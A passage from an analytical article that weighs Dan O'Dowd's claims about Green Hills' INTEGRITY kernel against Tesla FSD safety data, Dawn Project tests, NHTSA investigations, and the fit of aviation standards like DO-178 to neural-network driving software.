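Jaenicke's count of zero refers to CVEs, entries in a public catalog of known security flaws. CVELogic's *ghs integrity_rtos CVE Vulnerabilities (5)* lists five for the general INTEGRITY product.

NVD's *CVE-2019-7713* (2019), an entry in the US vulnerability database, describes one of the flaws. It was in an optional program for logging in to a device remotely, written by another company, Interpeak. When the program displayed certain information in its prompt, it could write past the end of its allotted memory, which is the kind of bug O'Dowd's coding rules should prevent. *PT-2019-18717* (2019), from the security company Positive Technologies, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

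Researchers at the security company Armis found a better-known group of flaws in IPnet, Interpeak's networking software. *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack (Update E)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers eleven flaws and lists versions of INTEGRITY from 2003 to 2006 among the affected products. An earlier edition, *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack (Update D)*, attributes three of the eleven to Interpeak's own IPnet. At least one of those three could let an attacker run code remotely. Green Hills told CISA that IPnet was a third-party add-on.

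None of this contradicts the claim about INTEGRITY-178. But in November 2004 Green Hills Software (2004) announced Interpeak's networking software for INTEGRITY-178, with remote login as an option. A system that used this software may have had some of the same flaws without anyone recording a vulnerability in INTEGRITY-178. The kernel should have confined an attacker to the partition containing the network software. That would be a real benefit, but the attacker could still have altered any unprotected data passing through that partition.

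A record of zero is also less impressive for a product that few outsiders can examine. The website CISO2CISO notes that the operating system runs mostly on military and police systems, and that skilled independent hackers might find flaws if they had access to it. A system's age isn't much reassurance either. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security and code that anyone can read. INTEGRITY-178 is much smaller, so it may well have far fewer flaws. Green Hills could test this by giving the source code to a model like Mythos and publishing the results.

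### "Never fails and can't be hacked"

O'Dowd's biography in International Policy Digest calls him an expert in software that "never fails and can't be hacked". The certificates support the weaker claim that NSA teams with access to the source code judged two versions of one kernel resistant to skilled attackers. Green Hills itself designed the kernel to shut down if it detects an internal failure, which is sensible but would still be a failure from a pilot's point of view.

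Moshe Shlisel runs GuardKnox, an Israeli car security company, and has worked on software for fighter jets and the Iron Dome missile defense system. He told Templeton that "claiming it can't be hacked is a contradiction in terms", and that engineers should design every system assuming someone will get in. Shlisel works with Green Hills and respects it, but he named many areas of vulnerability that the company has not worked in.

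Mark Miller, chief scientist at the software company Agoric, also objected that anyone who relies on a complex system has to trust other people to secure it, and can't fully check their work without knowing as much as they do. Miller thinks people can manage this problem but never solve it, and he called zero risk "security snake oil". O'Dowd replied that this is standard wisdom and wrong. He thinks experts don't try for perfect security because they have convinced themselves it is impossible.

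O'Dowd has a point about small programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia produced a computer-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof rules out whole classes of bugs, including writing past the end of memory, and covers more of the kernel's behavior than a proof of separation would. It is also public, which partly answers Miller, because customers don't have to take the developers' word for it. But it assumes that the hardware works, that about 600 lines of low-level code are correct and that the specification describes the right behavior. An attacker can still look for a way in through any of those, or trick someone into handing over a password.

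Failures of certified aircraft systems suggest that "never fails" is too strong as well. In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to restart their Boeing 787s periodically, because a software counter in the generators' control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. The units could then all shut down together and cut off the main electrical supply. The timing fits a counter that ticks 100 times a second and overflows at 2<sup>31</sup>, which it would reach in about 248.6 days. Boeing found this ordinary programming mistake in a laboratory. Tests can exercise every instruction and branch in a few minutes, so they can miss an overflow that takes eight months to occur.

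In 2016 the FAA issued another restart order for the 787, because its three flight control modules could all reset at once after 22 days of continuous power. Green Hills lists the 787's flight controls among the uses of INTEGRITY. The FAA described the symptom without identifying the faulty code, so the order is not evidence of a bug in the operating system. But if those modules were running INTEGRITY, they still had a dangerous fault.

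The Airbus recall of November 2025 involved a different kind of fault. An A320 had suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots, and Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. It called for immediate changes to about 6,000 aircraft, most of which only needed to return to an earlier version of the software. Apparently the newer version was more vulnerable to a hardware disturbance. A separation kernel would not necessarily have helped, because radiation can corrupt a program's data without another program crossing a boundary.

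### What it would cost

If O'Dowd's method costs $2,000 a line, which is within the range he gives, a 10,000-line kernel would cost $20 million. A modern car is often said to have 100 million lines of code, which would cost $200 billion, or roughly twice Tesla's annual revenue. If a carmaker sold 10 million cars with the same software, the kernel would add $2 to the price of each car, and the 100 million lines would add $20,000.

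The second figure is far too high for a sensible design, which would apply the method only to code that could endanger people. If that were only 1% of the code, and a separation kernel isolated it from the rest, the cost would fall to about $2 billion, or $200 per car. This result depends heavily on the 1% figure, which is only a guess.

The seL4 proof suggests that the price per line could come down. It took about 20 person-years, which at an assumed $200,000 each is $4 million, or around $460 per line, not counting the cost of writing the kernel. AI could make such proofs cheaper still, because a proof checker rejects a wrong proof regardless of its author. People would still have to decide what to prove, which is manageable for a kernel that has to keep programs apart but much harder for a program that has to recognize a pedestrian.

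## Tesla's public testing and whether aviation standards fit driving software

O'Dowd does not oppose self-driving cars. On the TWiT podcast he said they "just have to be well tested", and that Waymo had done a good job. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, spent years testing with trained employees behind the wheel before it carried passengers without a driver. Tesla released FSD as a beta to selected customers in October 2020 and later opened it to every buyer. In TechFinitive's *Meet Dan O'Dowd, Elon Musk's least favourite billionaire*, O'Dowd says ordinary owners don't know what to do when the software does something dumb, because they never went to defensive driving school.

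Training doesn't guarantee attention, however. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its paid safety driver was looking away from the road.

### Tesla's defense

Tesla made its fullest case to European regulators in *Article 39*, an application for exemptions from the usual rules. The company describes FSD as a Level 2 system, which means that the software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The car monitors the driver's attention and slows to a stop if the driver keeps ignoring its warnings. Tesla argues that the software's maneuvers should not be judged alone, because safety comes from the software and the driver together.

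Tesla also relies on the size of its fleet. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 10 million miles, a hundred test cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would meet it about once every two years. Owners, who drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025, would have met it about 200 times that year.

This is a good argument for collecting data from customers' cars, but a weaker one for letting unfinished software drive them. A car can record a strange situation while a human is driving. Letting FSD drive is mainly useful for learning how it handles problems caused by its own driving, and employees testing it could discover much of that too.

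In early 2022, Templeton called FSD primitive and highly unreliable, but more than 50,000 people were using it and he knew of no serious accidents. He concluded that supervision seemed to work even with untrained customers. O'Dowd had said that millions would die every day if FSD were released and became popular. Templeton dismissed this as hyperbole because nobody would release such a system for unsupervised driving.

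Templeton was more worried about a better version of FSD. A driver who has to step in every few minutes stays alert, but one who has to step in once a day may stop watching. He thought Tesla might have to change its approach when FSD got that good.

Crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, support this worry. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, studied crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 crashes for which investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of these, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. Most drivers braked in the last second or not at all, even though they had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. Tesla recalled the software in December 2023 to strengthen those checks.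 Because the study only looked at crashes, it doesn't show how often drivers stop watching, but it does show that legally responsible drivers don't always pay attention.

In 2025 a Florida jury assigned two thirds of the fault for one such death to the driver and one third to Tesla. The Tesla, on Autopilot, had run a stop sign and killed a woman standing beside a parked car while the driver reached for a dropped phone. O'Dowd did not mention the phone when he described the crash on the podcast.

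### What Tesla's crash rates measure

Tesla counted 830 major collisions in 4.39 billion miles of FSD driving, according to Teslarati. That is one every 5.3 million miles. Tesla estimates that the average American car has one every 660,000 miles, which would make FSD eight times safer.

Much of that gap probably comes from the way Tesla made the comparison. In a letter to NHTSA published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators listed the problems, most of which Reuters had uncovered. Tesla counted crashes of its own cars when an airbag went off, but counted crashes of other cars when a vehicle had to be towed, which includes many milder crashes. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla.

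Tesla also makes a fairer comparison, between FSD and Teslas that people drove themselves with automatic braking and similar features on. FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road. That would still be impressive if the driving conditions were similar, but Tesla admits that it couldn't adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or how hard the driving was.

Those omissions could matter a lot. As an invented example, suppose FSD and human drivers are equally safe, with 0.5 crashes per million miles in easy conditions and 2 in hard ones. People switch FSD off when driving gets difficult, so 95% of its miles are easy, compared with 70% of the miles people drive themselves:

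FSD: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.575 crashes per million miles

H: 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 2 = 0.95 crashes per million miles

FSD would appear to prevent 39% of crashes even if it prevented none. Tesla separates highways from city streets, which removes some of this bias, but nobody outside the company can tell how much is left.

O'Dowd says that FSD hands control back a second before an unavoidable crash so that Tesla can blame the driver. That wouldn't keep the crash out of Tesla's statistics, which include any crash within five seconds of FSD switching off. They would leave out a crash that happened ten seconds after the driver took over.

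All these rates describe a human and a computer driving together. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin give a rough idea of how the software performs with less human help, although many had a safety monitor on board. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000. The Dawn Project says this is four times the rate of the average human driver, who by Tesla's figures has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. This comparison is also shaky, because Tesla estimated the human figure by assuming that all American drivers have the same ratio of minor to major collisions as Tesla drivers, and because robotaxi reports may include bumps that Tesla's crash detection would miss.

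### The Dawn Project's tests

In 2022 the Dawn Project reviewed videos that Tesla owners had posted online and reported that FSD made a critical driving error about every 8 minutes. Owners might post their smoothest drives because they are fans or their scariest ones to get views, so it is hard to know which way the sample was biased. The figure is also for software that Tesla has since replaced many times.

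That summer the Dawn Project began staging its own tests, in which Teslas ran over child-sized mannequins. Tesla called the tests deceptive, said they misrepresented what its technology could do, and demanded that O'Dowd take the videos down. He instead paid for a Super Bowl advertisement in February 2023 that showed a Tesla passing a stopped school bus.

The Dawn Project (2026) describes a more careful version of the test from June 2025. A Tesla approached a school bus in Austin that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and a child mannequin crossed the road. In all eight runs, the car passed the bus and hit the mannequin without braking or alerting the driver.

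Eight runs are enough to establish a serious fault in that scene. If the car stopped one time in three on average, it would fail eight times in a row only about 4% of the time. But the runs don't show how often FSD passes real school buses, which it encounters in different places, weather and light. The Dawn Project also chose the scene, operated the car and released the video. NHTSA could settle the matter cheaply by borrowing a bus and repeating the test. O'Dowd said in August 2026 that he had just tried a new release and it still drove past the bus.

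The Dawn Project says its test recreated a March 2023 crash in North Carolina in which a Tesla badly injured a child who had just left a school bus. O'Dowd described that car as being "on self-driving", but NHTSA discusses the crash as an Autopilot case. The crash is therefore poor evidence that FSD has hit a child in this way.

### The figure of 60 deaths

O'Dowd said on the podcast that Tesla's technology had "killed 60 people". In April 2026 The Dawn Project had made the more careful claim that the technology had been "involved in" 59 deaths and 3,069 crashes since 2021. It attributed the numbers to NHTSA, which requires carmakers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was on within the 30 seconds before the crash. The reports cover both Autopilot and FSD, and a reported crash may have been someone else's fault.

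When NHTSA examined 956 alleged Autopilot crashes from before September 2023, 29 of them fatal, it set aside more than half of the fatal ones:

| NHTSA's finding | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|
| Autopilot on, and the car hit something in its path | 13 |
| FSD on | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or unrelated to the crash | 7 |
| Too little information | 4 |

An FSD crash in November 2023 killed another person, so federal documents tie at least two fatal crashes to FSD. The real number is probably higher. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matched federal reports to local news stories and found one fatal crash during a left turn at an intersection and another at a stop sign. Both suggest FSD was in use, because Autopilot isn't designed to turn at intersections or obey stop signs. Tesla blacks out the software version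 and the description of what happened in nearly every report, which keeps outsiders from telling which system was in use.

The crash total is still rising, though this may just reflect more driving. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added further cases in November.

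O'Dowd compares the 60 deaths with 27 for the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car notorious for its exploding fuel tank. Raw totals are misleading here because they ignore how far the cars were driven. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, and owners had driven 6.5 billion miles with FSD by the time of Tesla's European application. At the average rate, about 78 people would die over that distance, and the 60 also include deaths from billions of additional miles on Autopilot. The total alone therefore doesn't show that Teslas are unusually deadly. It doesn't prove they are safe either, because these cars are newer, they do much of their automated driving on highways, and a human catches many of the mistakes.

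In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded an investigation of how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, including the death in November 2023. Investigators found that FSD often failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired until just before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, and an upgrade of this kind typically comes before a recall.

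Another NHTSA investigation began with 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. The reports included 23 injuries. NHTSA has also been investigating how Tesla reports crashes, and in October 2026 it took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). But it closed an investigation of unexpected braking without requiring Tesla to do anything, after finding thousands of complaints but no crashes.

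### Why DO-178 doesn't fit a neural network

DO-178 suits code like the thrust reverser example, where each condition in the written requirement is also a condition in the code, so tests that cover the code also cover the requirement. This doesn't work for a neural network, whose behavior depends on millions or billions of learned numbers called weights.

Consider a simplified program that decides whether a picture contains a school bus:

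1. Multiply the pixel values by the weights and add up the results, many times with different weights.
2. Replace any negative sum with zero.
3. Repeat with further sets of weights, using the previous sums as the input.
4. If the final score is above 0.5, report a school bus.

Running the program on one picture of a bus can execute every line. The picture will produce both positive and negative sums, so it also tests step 2 both ways. With one more picture, this time without a bus, the tests meet the Level A coverage rule. The program could still miss every bus in the rain, and coverage would be just as complete with random weights.

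DO-178 requires engineers to trace each requirement to code and tests, and better requirements wouldn't make that possible for a neural network that drives a car. Nobody knows how to define a school bus in terms of pixels, and no engineer can identify the weights that make the car stop for one.

Developers can instead show the network many pictures and count its mistakes. If it recognizes all of 3,000 varied pictures of buses, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. They would need 3 billion pictures to show a miss rate below one in a billion this way, and the pictures would have to be a fair sample of what cars encounter.

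Aviation's safety target is fairly close to what cars achieve today. The failure rates allowed in Rushby's calculation add up to 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour for a whole aircraft. Americans die on the road at a rate of about one per 80 million miles, which at 30 miles per hour is roughly 4 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour. The hard part is proving that a neural network meets such a target before it goes on the road.

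A certified operating system wouldn't help the network recognize the bus or fix the hardware problem that O'Dowd considers probably fatal to Tesla's plans. The side cameras that detect cross traffic are on the pillars behind the driver's head. When a bush or truck blocks the view at an intersection, a human can lean forward to see, but a Tesla has to move its front end into the road. If O'Dowd is right, even perfect code wouldn't solve this. Aviation engineers might well catch the problem in their safety assessment of the whole vehicle, which is a good argument for copying that part of aviation's process.

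Rushby suggests that aviation's DO-178 process also works partly because aircraft change slowly, with new generations coming 10 or 20 years apart and resembling the old ones. Tesla, by contrast, can retrain its network and send the update to millions of cars several times a year.

### Standards for cars

Several standards deal with parts of the problem:

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
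| ISO 26262 | Faults in a car's electronics and software | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards when everything works as designed | Published in 2022 |
| UL 4600 | The safety argument for vehicles without a human driver | Third edition, 2023 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Machine learning in aviation | Still a draft in 2025 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance under human supervision | In force since 2024 |
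| UN regulation on automated driving | Cars that drive without supervision | Draft, scheduled for a vote in June 2026 |

ISO 26262, the automotive standard closest to DO-178, has the same gap. A neural network can miss a school bus even though no part has broken and no programmer has made a mistake. ISO 21448 is meant for such cases. Developers look for conditions the design can't handle, such as low sun behind a bus, and then improve the design, restrict where the car may drive, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

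UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, with evidence for each claim. This suits new technology because the developer can choose the evidence. But Rushby warns that such arguments can be hard to trust. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, a review found its safety case worthless.

The aviation industry is still working out its standards for machine learning. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE started working on them together in 2019, and their first standard is meant for networks that stop learning before they enter service. A regulator who wanted to apply aviation standards to FSD's network would therefore have had little to copy.

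### Approval before and after sale

Airlines can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has approved it. American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if something seems wrong. Those standards cover things like brakes and airbags, but none of them tests how well software drives.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had certified that the car met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, partly to learn which standards Tesla had decided did not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In aviation, the manufacturer and the regulator would have discussed which standards applied before the aircraft carried passengers.

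European regulators made Tesla present its evidence before approving FSD. Tesla told them that its neural network was "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" and asked for exemptions, including one that would let FSD exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic. It reported that its own engineering fleet had driven 793,000 test miles in eight European countries with no collisions due to FSD's performance. By July 2026 five countries had approved FSD, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Europe*.

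This is much closer to what O'Dowd wants, but 793,000 miles is a short distance for measuring a collision rate. Even with no collisions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one every 264,000 miles, which is worse than Tesla's estimate for the average American car. Tesla made up for the short distance with crash data from its American customers, so even Europe's more cautious process relied on the public testing that O'Dowd condemns.

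### The Waymo comparison

O'Dowd told TechFinitive that independent analysis shows Waymo reduces accidents by 80%, and that it is therefore safer than a human driver. Waymo's cars also depend heavily on neural networks, and nobody has approved their driving software under DO-178. In 2022 O'Dowd argued that testing could never prove such networks safe, but he now accepts crash statistics as proof of Waymo's safety.

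He could defend this by pointing to real differences between the companies. Waymo uses laser sensors as well as cameras, so one kind of sensor can catch what another misses. Its cars drive without anyone at the wheel, so its crash rate is a much better measure of the software than Tesla's is. Waymo also doesn't routinely black out its crash descriptions. The best-known comparisons with human drivers come from Waymo's researchers, but outsiders can check them against federal crash reports. These are reasons to trust Waymo more than Tesla, but they have little to do with how Green Hills writes operating systems.

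Waymo's record also includes errors that crash statistics miss. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses about 20 times. Nobody was hurt, so none of these incidents counted as a crash. Waymo recalled its software that December. Years of testing with trained employees had not prevented the same mistake that O'Dowd demonstrates with Teslas in staged tests.
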